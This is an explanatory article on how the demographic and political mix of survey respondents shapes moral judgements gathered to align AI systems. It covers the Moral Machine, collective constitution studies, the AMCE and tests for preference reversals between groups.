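# How Survey Sample Composition Affects the Moral Judgements Collected for AI Alignment

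## How moral judgements are collected for AI and from whom

An elicited moral judgement is a respondent's answer to a researcher's moral question. The respondent may choose between two outcomes, rate a reply, rank several replies or vote on a statement. AI developers and academic researchers collect thousands of these answers and use them to decide how AI systems should behave, and to train and test those systems. The respondents are always a sample of the public, such as visitors to a website or paid members of an online panel. The proportions of different groups in the sample (the *sample composition*) vary from study to study. If conservatives and liberals answer a moral question differently, the overall result depends partly on how many of each took part.

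One practical reason to ask laypeople, and not only ethicists, is that people can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they reject, as Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*. Someone can decline to buy a self-driving car that might sacrifice its passengers, or stay off the organ donor register, and then even a morally perfect algorithm does no good. The paper takes no side on whether developers should follow the public's preferences or try to change them, but either course requires knowing what those preferences are.

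### What the judgements are for

Some judgements inform the written rules that large developers publish for how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. The amount of public input varies. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers on the constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), and does not present the document as coming from the public. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked chatbot replies, and the company compared their rankings with those of an AI model told to apply the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec, some of which the company adopted and the rest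 of which it postponed or dropped. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gave the public a more direct role. In that study, 1,002 US adults voted on principles for a chatbot, and the team trained a model on the highest-scoring ones.

Other judgements are used directly to train models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They then fine-tuned (further trained) existing models, with separate models for the ratings from women, men, liberals, conservatives, White raters and Black raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released a much larger set of 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. Most training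 on human feedback fits a single reward model to everybody's answers. A reward model is a program that predicts which reply people will prefer. Ali and colleagues note that fitting only one amounts to averaging, which itself favours whatever view most raters hold.

The remaining use of human answers is to score models by how closely their answers match. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each scenario, and the researchers recommend larger samples from a wider range of cultures in future. A model's score can depend on whose answers are used. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, compared models with annotators from ten demographic groups. On three of the datasets, the models profiled were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On a fourth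 dataset, the closest group varied by model.

### The formats

In a *forced choice*, the respondent must pick one of two outcomes and cannot answer "neither" or "I don't know". Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, described two hypothetical patients by eight features, including child dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes, and asked who should get the only available kidney. For example, patient A might have two children and have waited one year, while patient B has no children and has waited six. Some studies let respondents avoid choosing. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, annotators could answer "neutral", and did so in 7% of their responses.

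A *rating scale* records how strongly someone holds a view. Ali and colleagues showed people a chatbot's reply to a question such as why women are "a pain", and asked them to rate their agreement that the reply was toxic on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) had people rate criteria that a reply might meet from −10 to +10. The sign shows whether the model should do the thing or avoid it, and the size of the number shows how much the respondent cares. If a manager asks a chatbot how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, for example, a respondent might give +8 to "warn the user about the legal risks" and −9 to "help, as long as the advice is legal".

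In *ranking*, respondents put several AI responses in order from best to worst. For example, a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and the respondent sorts four replies: one in favour, one against, one that lists pros and cons and one that declines to judge. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version in which people picked their favourite of four replies. In both versions, respondents can only choose among the replies they are shown, so a religious respondent cannot pick a reply that reflects their values if no model wrote one. Zhang and colleagues found that when models generated four replies in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

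*Voting on statements* collects judgements without showing people AI responses. Huang and colleagues used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. One statement was "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". Participants cast 38,252 votes. Software then sorted the voters into two opinion groups by how they voted, and the team scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, well below the 0.723 that a statement effectively needed to enter the constitution. The formula does not include group size, so a large group cannot simply outvote a small one. The choice of respondents still matters because it determines which opinion groups the software finds.

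### The average marginal component effect

Forced-choice studies often vary many features at once. The Moral Machine, a website with dilemmas about driverless cars, varied nine. Researchers commonly isolate each feature's influence by reporting the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which is the change in the probability of choosing an option when one of its features changes, averaged over the other features.

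An invented example shows the calculation. Respondents face dilemmas that set a young person against an old one, and they spare the young person in 70% of them and the old person in 30%. Changing a character from old to young therefore raises the chance of being spared from 0.30 to 0.70:

AMCE of youth = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

In this example, an AMCE of 0.40 means that people spare the young in 70% of the dilemmas, not that 40% of people prefer to spare the young. An AMCE of −0.40 would mean an equally strong preference for sparing the old, and zero would mean that age made no difference on average.

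The AMCE is an average over both scenarios and respondents. An AMCE of 0.40 for sparing the young could combine an effect of 0.60 when the young person crosses the road legally with an effect of 0.20 when the young person is jaywalking, if the two cases are equally common. It could also mean that every respondent spares the young seven times in ten, or that seven respondents in ten always spare the young while the other three always spare the old. Respondents have a real moral disagreement with one another only in the latter case.

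### Who answers

The *target population* is the people whose judgements a study claims to describe. It could be all adults in a country, the users of a product, or humanity. How well the respondents represent this population depends on how they came to take part.

A *self-selected* sample consists of people who choose to take part. The Moral Machine gathered forty million decisions this way. Its creators' article in Behavioral Scientist, *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, describes the visitors as internet-connected, tech-savvy people who were curious about driverless cars. More visitors of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more representative.

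For a *probability* sample, researchers draw people at random from a list or frame that covers the target population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Within chance error, the random draw makes the sample match the population even on traits that nobody thought to measure. In practice, many of the people drawn refuse. The Behavioral Scientist piece makes this criticism of telephone and face-to-face polls, which include only people willing to take part.

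Most of the AI studies above used a method in between. They recruited through commercial panels and data-labelling companies and set *quotas*, which are target numbers for groups such as women or people over 55. Authors often call the resulting sample "representative", meaning that it matches the population on a short list of traits, but it may not match on others. Suppose half of a country's adults attend religious services, with the same share among men and women, young and old. If a recruiter fills every age and sex quota from an online panel in which only 30% attend, the sample will match the population on age and sex, but only 30% of it will attend services. Age and sex quotas correct religious attendance only to the extent that age and sex predict it, and in this example they do not.

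Samples can also be politically unbalanced. Zhang and colleagues built a subset of 350 US annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, in which 33.7% lean left and 14.5% lean right. That gap is about three points wider than among all 672 US annotators, of whom 32.8% lean left and 16.8% lean right. The team recorded political orientation but did not match on it, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative. Ali and colleagues aimed for political balance when they recruited on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, but 587 of their participants called themselves liberal or rather liberal and 208 called themselves conservative or rather conservative.

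Whether a left-leaning sample is an error depends on the population it is meant to represent. Zhang and colleagues wanted their 350 participants to mirror the users of generative AI, who may also lean left. The same sample would be harder to defend as representative of all US adults.

### Measuring political ideology

Calling a sample unbalanced on politics assumes a way of telling who is conservative. Surveys use three, and they do not agree.

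With *self-placement*, respondents rate their own political views on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. With *party* measures, they report which party they identify with or lean towards. With *issue scales*, they answer questions about concrete policies such as taxes or abortion instead of choosing a label, and researchers add up the answers.

The polling company Gallup found that 35% of Americans called themselves conservative in 2025, 28% liberal and 33% moderate. Yet FOX LA's *More Americans identify as political independents than ever, poll finds* reports that, according to Gallup, 47% were Democrats or leaned Democratic that year, while 42% were Republicans or leaned Republican. This difference is possible because many Democrats do not call themselves liberal. In January 2025, Gallup found that 49% of Democrats and Democratic leaners called themselves liberal, 43% moderate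 and 6% conservative.

Ali and colleagues asked participants both which party they supported and where they placed themselves politically, and found a similar mismatch. In their sample, 193 people chose the Republicans, 56 the German Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and 28 the far-right AfD. Of these 277 supporters of right-of-centre parties, at least 69 must have described themselves as something other than conservative, because only 208 participants in the whole sample placed themselves on the conservative side.

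Issue scales add another complication because a person can be conservative on some issues and liberal on others. A Democrat who opposes abortion, wants higher taxes on the rich and calls herself "moderate" counts as left by party and centre by self-placement. An issue scale could put her almost anywhere, depending on how many of its questions concern abortion and how many concern taxes. A study that reports what "conservatives" think has therefore had to choose how to classify people.

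### The central question

Research teams can have good reasons for recruiting participants differently, and their choices change who ends up in the sample. Huang and colleagues matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without that filter had produced poor data. Zhang and colleagues matched on ethnicity but not on income. OpenAI recruited across 19 countries but required participants to read English, and acknowledges that this introduced selection bias.

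Any finding of this kind raises the question of whether its conclusion would hold with a different but equally defensible set of respondents, meaning one that a careful researcher could have used for the same purpose. A poll of one party's members would probably give different answers from a poll of all adults, but that is no objection to the second poll, because nobody would offer the first as a picture of all adults. The difference is worrying when both samples are defensible and they lead to different conclusions. Whether a conclusion holds also depends on how strong it is. If another reasonable sample moved the invented AMCE from 0.40 to 0.15, the result would still support "people would rather spare the young" but no longer "people strongly prefer to spare the young".

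## When the direction or size of a preference counts as unstable

When researchers pool answers from two groups, they get an average of the groups' estimates, weighted by each group's share of the sample. Anyone who knows both estimates can calculate the result for any other mix of the two groups, which helps show whether another defensible sample would change the conclusion.

### The pooled estimate and the threshold share

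Suppose a sample contains only conservatives and liberals. Let A be the conservatives' preference (their *group estimate*), B the liberals' preference, and p the conservatives' share of the sample. Then

pooled estimate = pA + (1 − p)B

The pooled estimate is B for an all-liberal sample (p = 0) and A for an all-conservative sample (p = 1), and it changes linearly in between. Replacing ten percentage points of liberals with conservatives shifts it by a tenth of the gap A − B.

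The sign of the estimate shows the *direction* of the preference, meaning which option it favours, and the distance from zero shows its *size*. The *threshold share* is the value of p at which the direction changes. To find it, set the pooled estimate to zero and solve for p:

pA + (1 − p)B = 0

p(A − B) = −B

p = −B / (A − B)

In a hypothetical study of whether a driverless car should save its passengers or the pedestrians in its path, a positive number favours the passengers. Conservatives score +0.20 and liberals −0.10, so the threshold share of conservatives is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. The overall result favours the passengers if conservatives make up more than a third of the sample and the pedestrians if they make up less, even when each group's preferences stay the same.

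In another hypothetical question, the same people compare pedestrians who cross legally with jaywalkers. Both groups favour the legal crossers, conservatives at +0.40 and liberals at +0.10. The formula gives −0.10 / 0.30, or minus one third, which is not a possible share, so no mix of these two groups favours the jaywalkers. The size of the preference still depends on the mix, ranging from 0.10 to 0.40. The groups are 0.30 apart on both questions, so a given change in the mix moves both results by the same amount. The passenger result is less stable only because the two groups' scores lie on either side of zero, so changing the mix can reverse the preference.

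A threshold share exists between 0 and 1 only when A and B have opposite signs. The same logic applies to any number of groups, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest group estimates.

Real samples differ enough in political mix to reverse the preference in the invented passenger question. Of the participants in Ali and colleagues' study who placed themselves on the liberal or conservative side, 26% were conservative. Excluding moderates, Gallup's 2025 figures for US adults give 56%. The passenger question gives −0.02 with Ali and colleagues' mix, slightly in favour of pedestrians, and +0.07 with Gallup's mix, in favour of passengers. The jaywalking question gives 0.18 and 0.27, so the direction of that preference doesn't change.

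The threshold share is also an estimate, and it is rough when the groups are small. The threshold would be 20% conservatives if the liberals' true preference about passengers were −0.05 instead of −0.10, and 43% if it were −0.15.

When some people answer more questions than others, p has to be calculated from the number of answers, not the number of people. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged 13 dilemmas per session and could complete as many sessions as they wished or leave midway (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). If a third of the visitors to such a site are conservatives, the rest are liberals, and each conservative answers twice as many dilemmas as each liberal, conservatives supply half of the answers.

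The formula's weakest assumption is that A and B stay fixed when recruitment changes. The liberals' +0.10 on jaywalking could be an average of +0.20 among the two thirds who are over 30 and −0.10 among the third who are younger. If a panel's liberals all came from the younger group, B would be −0.10, and a threshold would appear at 20% conservatives where there was none before. The finding that no share changes the direction therefore applies only to one way of dividing the sample, and *within-group variation* (disagreement among members of the same group) can make it false.

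### Four kinds of instability

The most serious kind is a *reversal*, in which two groups, or two plausible sample compositions, favour opposite options. Two groups can favour opposite options while the pooled direction remains stable. If every defensible sample for the passenger question contained between 40% and 60% conservatives, the pooled estimate would stay between +0.02 and +0.08. A developer could then report that the population as a whole leans towards passengers, but not that liberals do.

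A preference also counts as unstable if it keeps its direction but its *size changes by more than a margin fixed in advance*. The change equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the change in their shares. In the jaywalking example, the move from 26% to 56% conservatives changes the pooled estimate by 0.09. That is stable under a margin of 0.10 but unstable under a margin of 0.05, so researchers need to choose the margin before they see the data, or they could pick the one that gives the result they prefer. Someone who only wants to know whether law-abiding pedestrians should get some priority can accept a wider margin than someone training a model to reproduce how often the public makes each choice.

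The *rank order* of several preferences can change even when each keeps its direction. Suppose conservatives score 0.30 for sparing the young and 0.50 for sparing the law-abiding, while liberals score 0.40 and 0.20. Both groups favour the young and the law-abiding, but conservatives put legality first and liberals put youth first. The threshold formula also works here if A and B are each group's legality score minus its youth score, which gives A = 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 for conservatives and B = 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 for liberals. The threshold is 0.20 / 0.40, so the pooled order changes when conservatives make up 50% of the sample. The order matters whenever the two preferences conflict, as when a car must hit either a child crossing on red or an old man crossing on green.

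Finally, an estimate may be *too imprecise to have a known direction*. A result of +0.03 with a margin of error of 0.10 is compatible with true values from −0.07 to +0.13. Surveying more respondents of the same kind would make the direction clear, but it would not remove a real reversal or a real change in size. Imprecision is easy to confuse with these real differences. If one small study finds +0.03 and another −0.02, the samples appear to disagree, but the difference could easily be chance.

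### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one

Many reports of group differences rest on a faulty comparison. A researcher tests each group separately, finds a *statistically significant* preference (one whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero) in only one of them, and concludes that the groups differ. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) states the objection in its title.

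Suppose 200 liberals and 200 conservatives each judge one dilemma, and 58% of the liberals and 54% of the conservatives choose to save the pedestrians. Each share has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so only the liberals' share is significantly above an even split. But the two shares do not differ significantly from each other, because the gap between them is only 4 points. Both groups contribute error to that gap, so its margin is wider than the margin on either share. The results therefore do not support the claim that liberals favour pedestrians while conservatives are indifferent.

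Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give the formula for the standard error of such a gap. (A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from chance alone.) For two groups of n people each and shares near 50%, it is

standard error = 0.5 × √(2/n)

With 200 people per group, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points. The 4-point gap in the example is therefore compatible with liberals being anywhere from 14 points more favourable to pedestrians to 6 points less favourable.

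Even a large difference between two p-values can mean little. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the true effect were zero. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, and 0.2, which most would dismiss. The results are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so they are about 1.5 standard errors apart. But the difference between them has a standard error 1.4 times as large as either result's own, so it is only about 1.1 of its own standard errors from zero, which is well within the range of chance.

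The remedy is to test the gap directly, which takes many people. For a true gap of 4 points, a study needs about 1,250 people per group for an even chance of a significant result, and about 2,450 for an 80% chance. The margin of error is also wider for an AMCE than for a share. In a direct choice between young and old, the AMCE is the difference between the two shares, so a one-point change in either share changes the AMCE by two points. With 200 people per group and one dilemma each, the margin of error on the gap between two groups' AMCEs is about 0.20.

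Asking each person more questions narrows the margin of error, but by less than getting the same number of extra answers from new people would. If each of 200 people answers nine similar questions identically, the 1,800 answers contain no more information about the group than 200 would. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, 14,239 respondents each compared nine pairs of policy proposals. It clusters the standard errors by respondent instead of treating each person's answers as independent observations.

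### Testing for a reversal and testing for agreement

A significant gap between two groups shows that they differ, but not whether they favour opposite options. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a drug works better in some patients than in others. The textbook chapter *Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes* calls an interaction *quantitative* when the effect varies in size but has the same direction in every subgroup, and *qualitative* when the direction also varies. In a qualitative interaction, the treatment helps some patients and harms others.

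In 1985 Gail and Simon published a test for qualitative interaction, where an effect is positive in some groups and negative in others. The null hypothesis is that the true effects are all zero or positive, or all zero or negative. The researcher divides each group's estimate by its standard error and squares the result, then adds up the squares separately for positive and negative estimates. The smaller sum is the test statistic. It is zero if all the estimates point the same way, and can be large only if there is solid evidence of both positive and negative effects.

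For two groups, the smaller sum has to exceed 2.71 for a reversal to be significant at the 5% level. On the passenger question, with conservatives at +0.20 and liberals at −0.10, having 400 people in each group judge one dilemma each would give each group's estimate a standard error of about 0.05. The conservatives' sum is then (0.20/0.05)² = 16 and the liberals' is (−0.10/0.05)² = 4, so the reversal is significant. With only 200 people per group, the standard error rises to about 0.07, the liberals' sum falls to 2, and the reversal is no longer significant. The gap between the groups is still three standard errors, so a researcher could say that conservatives and liberals differ, but not that they favour opposite options.

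The critical value rises with the number of groups, to 5.43 for four, because each extra group is another chance for an estimate to have the wrong sign by luck. If a study divides its respondents into dozens of countries, a few estimates will nearly always be below zero, which alone is weak evidence that any country truly disagrees.

To show that two groups share a direction, a researcher has to establish that direction in each group. Failing to find a reversal is not enough, because a small study can miss a real one. In the jaywalking example, 400 people per group would be enough, because the liberals' +0.10 would be two standard errors above zero and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645. With 200 per group, the liberals' estimate would fall short of that threshold, and their direction would be unknown.

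To show that two groups' preferences are similar in size, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. The researcher first sets the largest gap that would be too small to matter, say 10 percentage points. The test assumes that the true gap is at least that large in either direction, whereas a standard test assumes that there is no gap. The researcher can reject this assumption if the entire 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −10 and +10 percentage points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

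With 200 people per group, this interval extends about 8.2 points either side of the observed gap. For an observed gap of 2 points, it runs from −6.2 to +10.2, and the test narrowly fails because the upper end is above 10. With 400 per group, it runs from about −3.8 to +7.8, and the researcher can conclude that any gap is smaller than 10 points. In a very large study, two groups can be both significantly different and equivalent. For example, a 1-point gap in a sample of millions is almost certainly real but too small to matter under this margin.

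### Errors of sign and magnitude

Reporting only the group differences that reach significance causes another problem. A small study produces noisy estimates, and only the extreme ones reach significance. Gelman and Carlin describe two kinds of error in these significant estimates. A *Type S error* (for sign) is a significant estimate that points in the wrong direction. A *Type M error* (for magnitude) is a significant estimate that is far from the true size. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true size.

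Both depend on how large the true effect is compared with the standard error. The table applies their formulas to the gap between two groups of 200 people. The standard error of that gap is 5 points, so an observed gap is significant only if it is about 10 points or more.

| True gap between the groups | Chance of a significant result | Chance that a significant result has the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
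|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 13% | 5.9 times |
| 5 points | 17% | 1% | 2.5 times |
| 10 points | 52% | under 0.01% | 1.4 times |
| 14 points | 80% | under 0.001% | 1.1 times |

Exaggeration is more common than an error of sign. When the true gap is 5 points, a significant result almost always has the right sign but overstates the gap by a factor of two and a half. Sign errors become a serious risk only when the true gap is a small fraction of the standard error.

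One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a 2013 study which reported that women's voting preferences before the 2012 US election differed by 17 percentage points depending on the stage of their menstrual cycle. The result was statistically significant, with a standard error of 8.1 points. But Barack Obama's support in the polls had varied by only 7 points during the campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference was 2 points, a study of this design had a 6% chance of finding a significant result. Such a result would have had the wrong sign 24% of the time and would have overstated the size of the difference almost tenfold on average.

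Even a sample of a few thousand people can produce a result in the wrong direction. A study of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first. Most known influences on the sex of babies shift the probability by about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from that study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

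These calculations need a realistic estimate of the true effect from outside the study. If a researcher uses the study's own significant estimate, an exaggerated result will make the sample look adequate. If no earlier research has measured political or religious gaps on a new moral question, Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of values.

The status of the method is less clear than the 2014 article suggests. Gelman later wrote, in *more on my paper with john carlin on type m and type s errors* (2016), that he would not typically use these tools himself because he does not want to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since the 2014 article recommends design calculations both before and after data collection. The arithmetic still applies to anyone who searches a dataset for significant group differences,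 and moral-judgement studies allow many such comparisons. A team that compares groups on six traits across nine features makes 54 comparisons, and would expect two or three significant differences at the 5% level even if the groups did not differ.

### The reference category in choice experiments

Awad and colleagues analysed the Moral Machine as a *conjoint experiment*, a forced-choice study that varies several features at once. The usual measure in such studies, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), always compares one level of a feature with a *reference level*, as the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) states. An AMCE for "child" has no meaning until the researcher specifies whether the comparison is with an adult or an elderly person.

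Within a single group this is harmless. Between groups it can create differences or hide them, as Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley showed in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (2019) with examples from published articles. Suppose a study varies the age of the people at risk, with all three ages equally common, and finds these rates of sparing them:

| Person at risk | Liberals spare | Conservatives spare |
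|---|---|---|
| Child | 60% | 60% |
| Adult | 50% | 55% |
| Elderly person | 40% | 35% |

Liberals and conservatives spare children equally often, but they differ in how often they spare adults and elderly people. Because the AMCE of being a child is measured relative to either adults or elderly people, the choice of reference affects which group appears to care more about saving children. With elderly people as the reference, the AMCE is 0.20 among liberals and 0.25 among conservatives, so conservatives appear to care more. With adults as the reference, it is 0.10 among liberals and 0.05 among conservatives, so liberals appear to care more.

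Leeper and colleagues recommend comparing *marginal means* instead. A marginal mean is the average rate at which respondents choose options with a given level, as shown in the table, and it requires no reference. They also recommend an omnibus F-test, which compares a statistical model in which both groups have the same preferences with one in which they may differ at every level. It tests whether the second model fits better than chance would explain, and the result doesn't depend on the reference. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* follows the first recommendation, with marginal means in the main text and AMCEs in the supplement.

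In forced choices, the marginal means in each column must average 50% when the levels are equally common, so conservatives cannot spare adults more often without sparing someone else less often. They spare adults 5 points more often than liberals do and elderly people 5 points less often, so these differences should be counted as one disagreement.

The choice of reference level cannot distort the results of a forced choice between only two equally common levels, because swapping the reference reverses the sign in both groups without changing the size of either preference. Some of the Moral Machine's results avoid the problem for this reason. For example, Awad and colleagues restricted their main analysis of social status to homeless people against executives. But their age dilemmas used children, adults and elderly people, and their fitness dilemmas also had three levels, so a comparison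 of groups on those features depends on which levels the analyst chooses to contrast.

### When the average and the majority disagree

An AMCE can be positive even when most respondents prefer the opposite. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik proved this in 2021 for studies of elections. According to a reply by Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2022), they concluded that political scientists can learn little from the AMCE about the questions that interest them.

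Bansak and colleagues illustrate the mathematics with voters who rank candidates on three features that each have two values. The same example works for kidney patients who are young or old, have children or not, and have waited a long or a short time. Suppose 30% of respondents always choose a young patient over an old one. The other 70% prefer the older patient, but consider age only when the two patients match on children and waiting time.

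For respondents who look at age first, a young patient always beats an old rival and beats a young rival half the time. Against a random rival, who is equally likely to be young or old, the young patient therefore wins 75% of the time and an old patient wins 25%, which makes the AMCE of youth 0.50. For respondents who look at age last, age matters only in the quarter of pairings where the other two features match. Their AMCE is a quarter as large and has the opposite sign, −0.125. The pooled AMCE is

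0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × (−0.125) = +0.0625

The study reports a preference for the young, although 70% of respondents would choose the older of two otherwise identical patients. The AMCE changes sign when respondents who look at age first make up 20% of the sample (0.125 / 0.625, from the pooled-estimate formula), but the majority changes only at 50%. Between those shares, the AMCE and the majority point in opposite directions. Raising the group's share from 15% to 30% therefore reverses only the AMCE, while raising it from 45% to 55% reverses only the majority.

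The example also shows why the sizes of AMCEs from different designs are hard to compare. Respondents who always choose the young have an AMCE of 0.50 here, because half of the rivals are young too. If every question paired a young patient with an old one, their AMCE would be 1.00.

Bansak and colleagues accept the mathematics and extend the proof to a wider range of designs, but they reject the conclusion. They regard the mixing of direction and intensity as an advantage, because real candidates differ in many ways at once and a voter's weak preferences rarely decide their vote. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but hardly anyone would vote on that basis. A measure of how many people prefer right-handed candidates would be very high, while the AMCE would be close to zero, which better reflects how people vote. In an election that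 resembles the experiment, the AMCE also equals the feature's average effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote. Bansak and colleagues reviewed 82 articles on voting and found that 87% studied vote shares or the individual choices behind them.

They also warn that an AMCE of 0.10 does not mean that the feature raises a candidate's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Researchers cannot easily recover the majority's preference from the same data either. Each respondent answers only a few questions about any one feature, so sorting individuals into supporters and opponents produces many mistakes.

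The reply is convincing for elections, where two candidates almost never differ in only one respect, but decisions by machines can be simpler. A hospital's software might need a tie-breaker for patients who differ only in age. What matters then is which patient people would choose in exactly that case, and 70% of the respondents in the example would choose the older one. The AMCE would lead the hospital to choose the younger one. It would be the better guide for software that ranks patients who differ in many respects, because it reflects how much weight people give to age when other things are at stake. For the tie-breaker, a researcher would do better to ask about age directly, as Bansak and colleagues also suggest for anyone who wants to know how many people prefer a single feature.

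## The view that groups share a direction and differ in strength

When groups favour the same option and differ only in how strongly they favour it, pooling their answers can misstate the strength of the preference but not its direction. Several large studies suggest that groups usually differ in this way.

### The Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine is by far the largest of these studies. Awad and colleagues opened its website in June 2016 and by the end of 2017 had collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of up to five characters if it stayed on course and another group if it swerved. Visitors clicked the outcome they preferred. The 20 possible characters included a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a male executive, a homeless person,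 a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Six of the nine attributes concerned the characters: their species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Each session of 13 dilemmas contained two on each of these attributes and one with randomly chosen characters. Gender dilemmas set female characters against their male counterparts, such as a female doctor and a girl against a male doctor and a boy. The software randomised the other three attributes across all the dilemmas: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. A preference for law-abiding pedestrians therefore cannot explain an apparent preference for women.

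Visitors favoured, in roughly descending order of strength, humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, legal crossers over jaywalkers, high status over low, the fit over the less fit, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. The AMCE for youth was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group in about three quarters of the age dilemmas. The AMCE for staying on course was 0.06, so they chose that option only 53% of the time.

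### Six traits and no reversal

From October 2016, visitors who finished a session could answer questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues used the answers of 492,921 people to look for groups with opposite preferences. For politics, they compared the most progressive quarter of respondents with the most conservative quarter and left out the middle half, as their supplement explains. They treated age and religiosity the same way. For income, they compared people earning under $10,000 a year with people earning over $80,000. For education, they compared people who had at most a high school or vocational qualification to people who had a graduate degree.

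Splitting respondents into two groups on each of six traits and estimating nine preferences per group gives 108 estimates, all in the same direction as the pooled result. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

Chance does not plausibly explain this agreement. A quarter of the respondents is about 123,000 people, and if each judged two gender dilemmas, the standard error of the group's AMCE would be about 0.002. Samples this large can establish the direction within each group. Comparing the outer quarters was also a harder test than comparing the two halves, because people at the two ends of the political scale should differ more than people on either side of its centre.

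The traits were correlated (female respondents, for example, were more likely to be young), so Awad and colleagues also estimated the effects of all six together. The outcome in this regression was whether the respondent chose the generally preferred option, coded as 1 or 0. Age, income, politics and religiosity were measured in standard deviations, so each of their coefficients gave the change in the probability of choosing that option for someone one standard deviation higher on the trait. Every coefficient was below 0.1, and the team concluded that the traits had no sizeable effect. Gender and religiosity had the most notable effects, while politics did not stand out.

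According to the article's text, men were "0.06% less inclined to spare females", but the gap was almost certainly 6 percentage points, which is what a coefficient of 0.06 means on an outcome coded 0 or 1. With about a million gender dilemmas in the data, the standard error of the gap between men and women is around 0.1 percentage points, so a true gap of 0.06 percentage points would be too small to detect.

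On this reading, a limit of 0.1 is fairly generous. If men and women differ by 6 points in how often they spare women, their AMCEs differ by 0.12, because every woman spared is also a man not spared. For politics, the limit applies to each standard deviation. On a bell-shaped scale, the average members of the top and bottom quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient just under 0.1 would allow a gap of almost 25 points between them. The regression therefore allows substantial differences in strength. The evidence for a shared direction comes from the 108 signs.

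Even a real difference in strength may barely change the pooled result. About 28% of the respondents were women. If the AMCEs of men and women differ by 0.12, raising the share of women to 50% would increase the pooled AMCE by only 0.22 × 0.12, or about 0.03. Awad and colleagues called the individual differences "theoretically important, but not essential information for policymakers".

Two features of the design weaken this conclusion for politics in particular. Respondents always stated their political views after judging the dilemmas, so the dilemmas may have influenced what they reported. In the supplement, the team rates this risk as low, but higher for political and religious views than for age or income. The team also looked for reversals on only one trait at a time, which can miss reversals among people who share several traits, especially when the pooled preference is weak. For example,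 if 53% of all respondents prefer the car to stay on course, and being young and being secular each lower that share by 2 points, then 51% of young people and 51% of secular people would still prefer staying on course. Only 49% of people who are both young and secular would, so that group would favour swerving.

### Stronger and weaker preferences across countries

Countries differed more than the demographic groups did. Awad and colleagues calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then used a clustering method that starts with every country on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar ones, which produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some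 territories with French influence.

The preferences for young people and for high-status people were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and for fit people. All three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers, to about the same extent.

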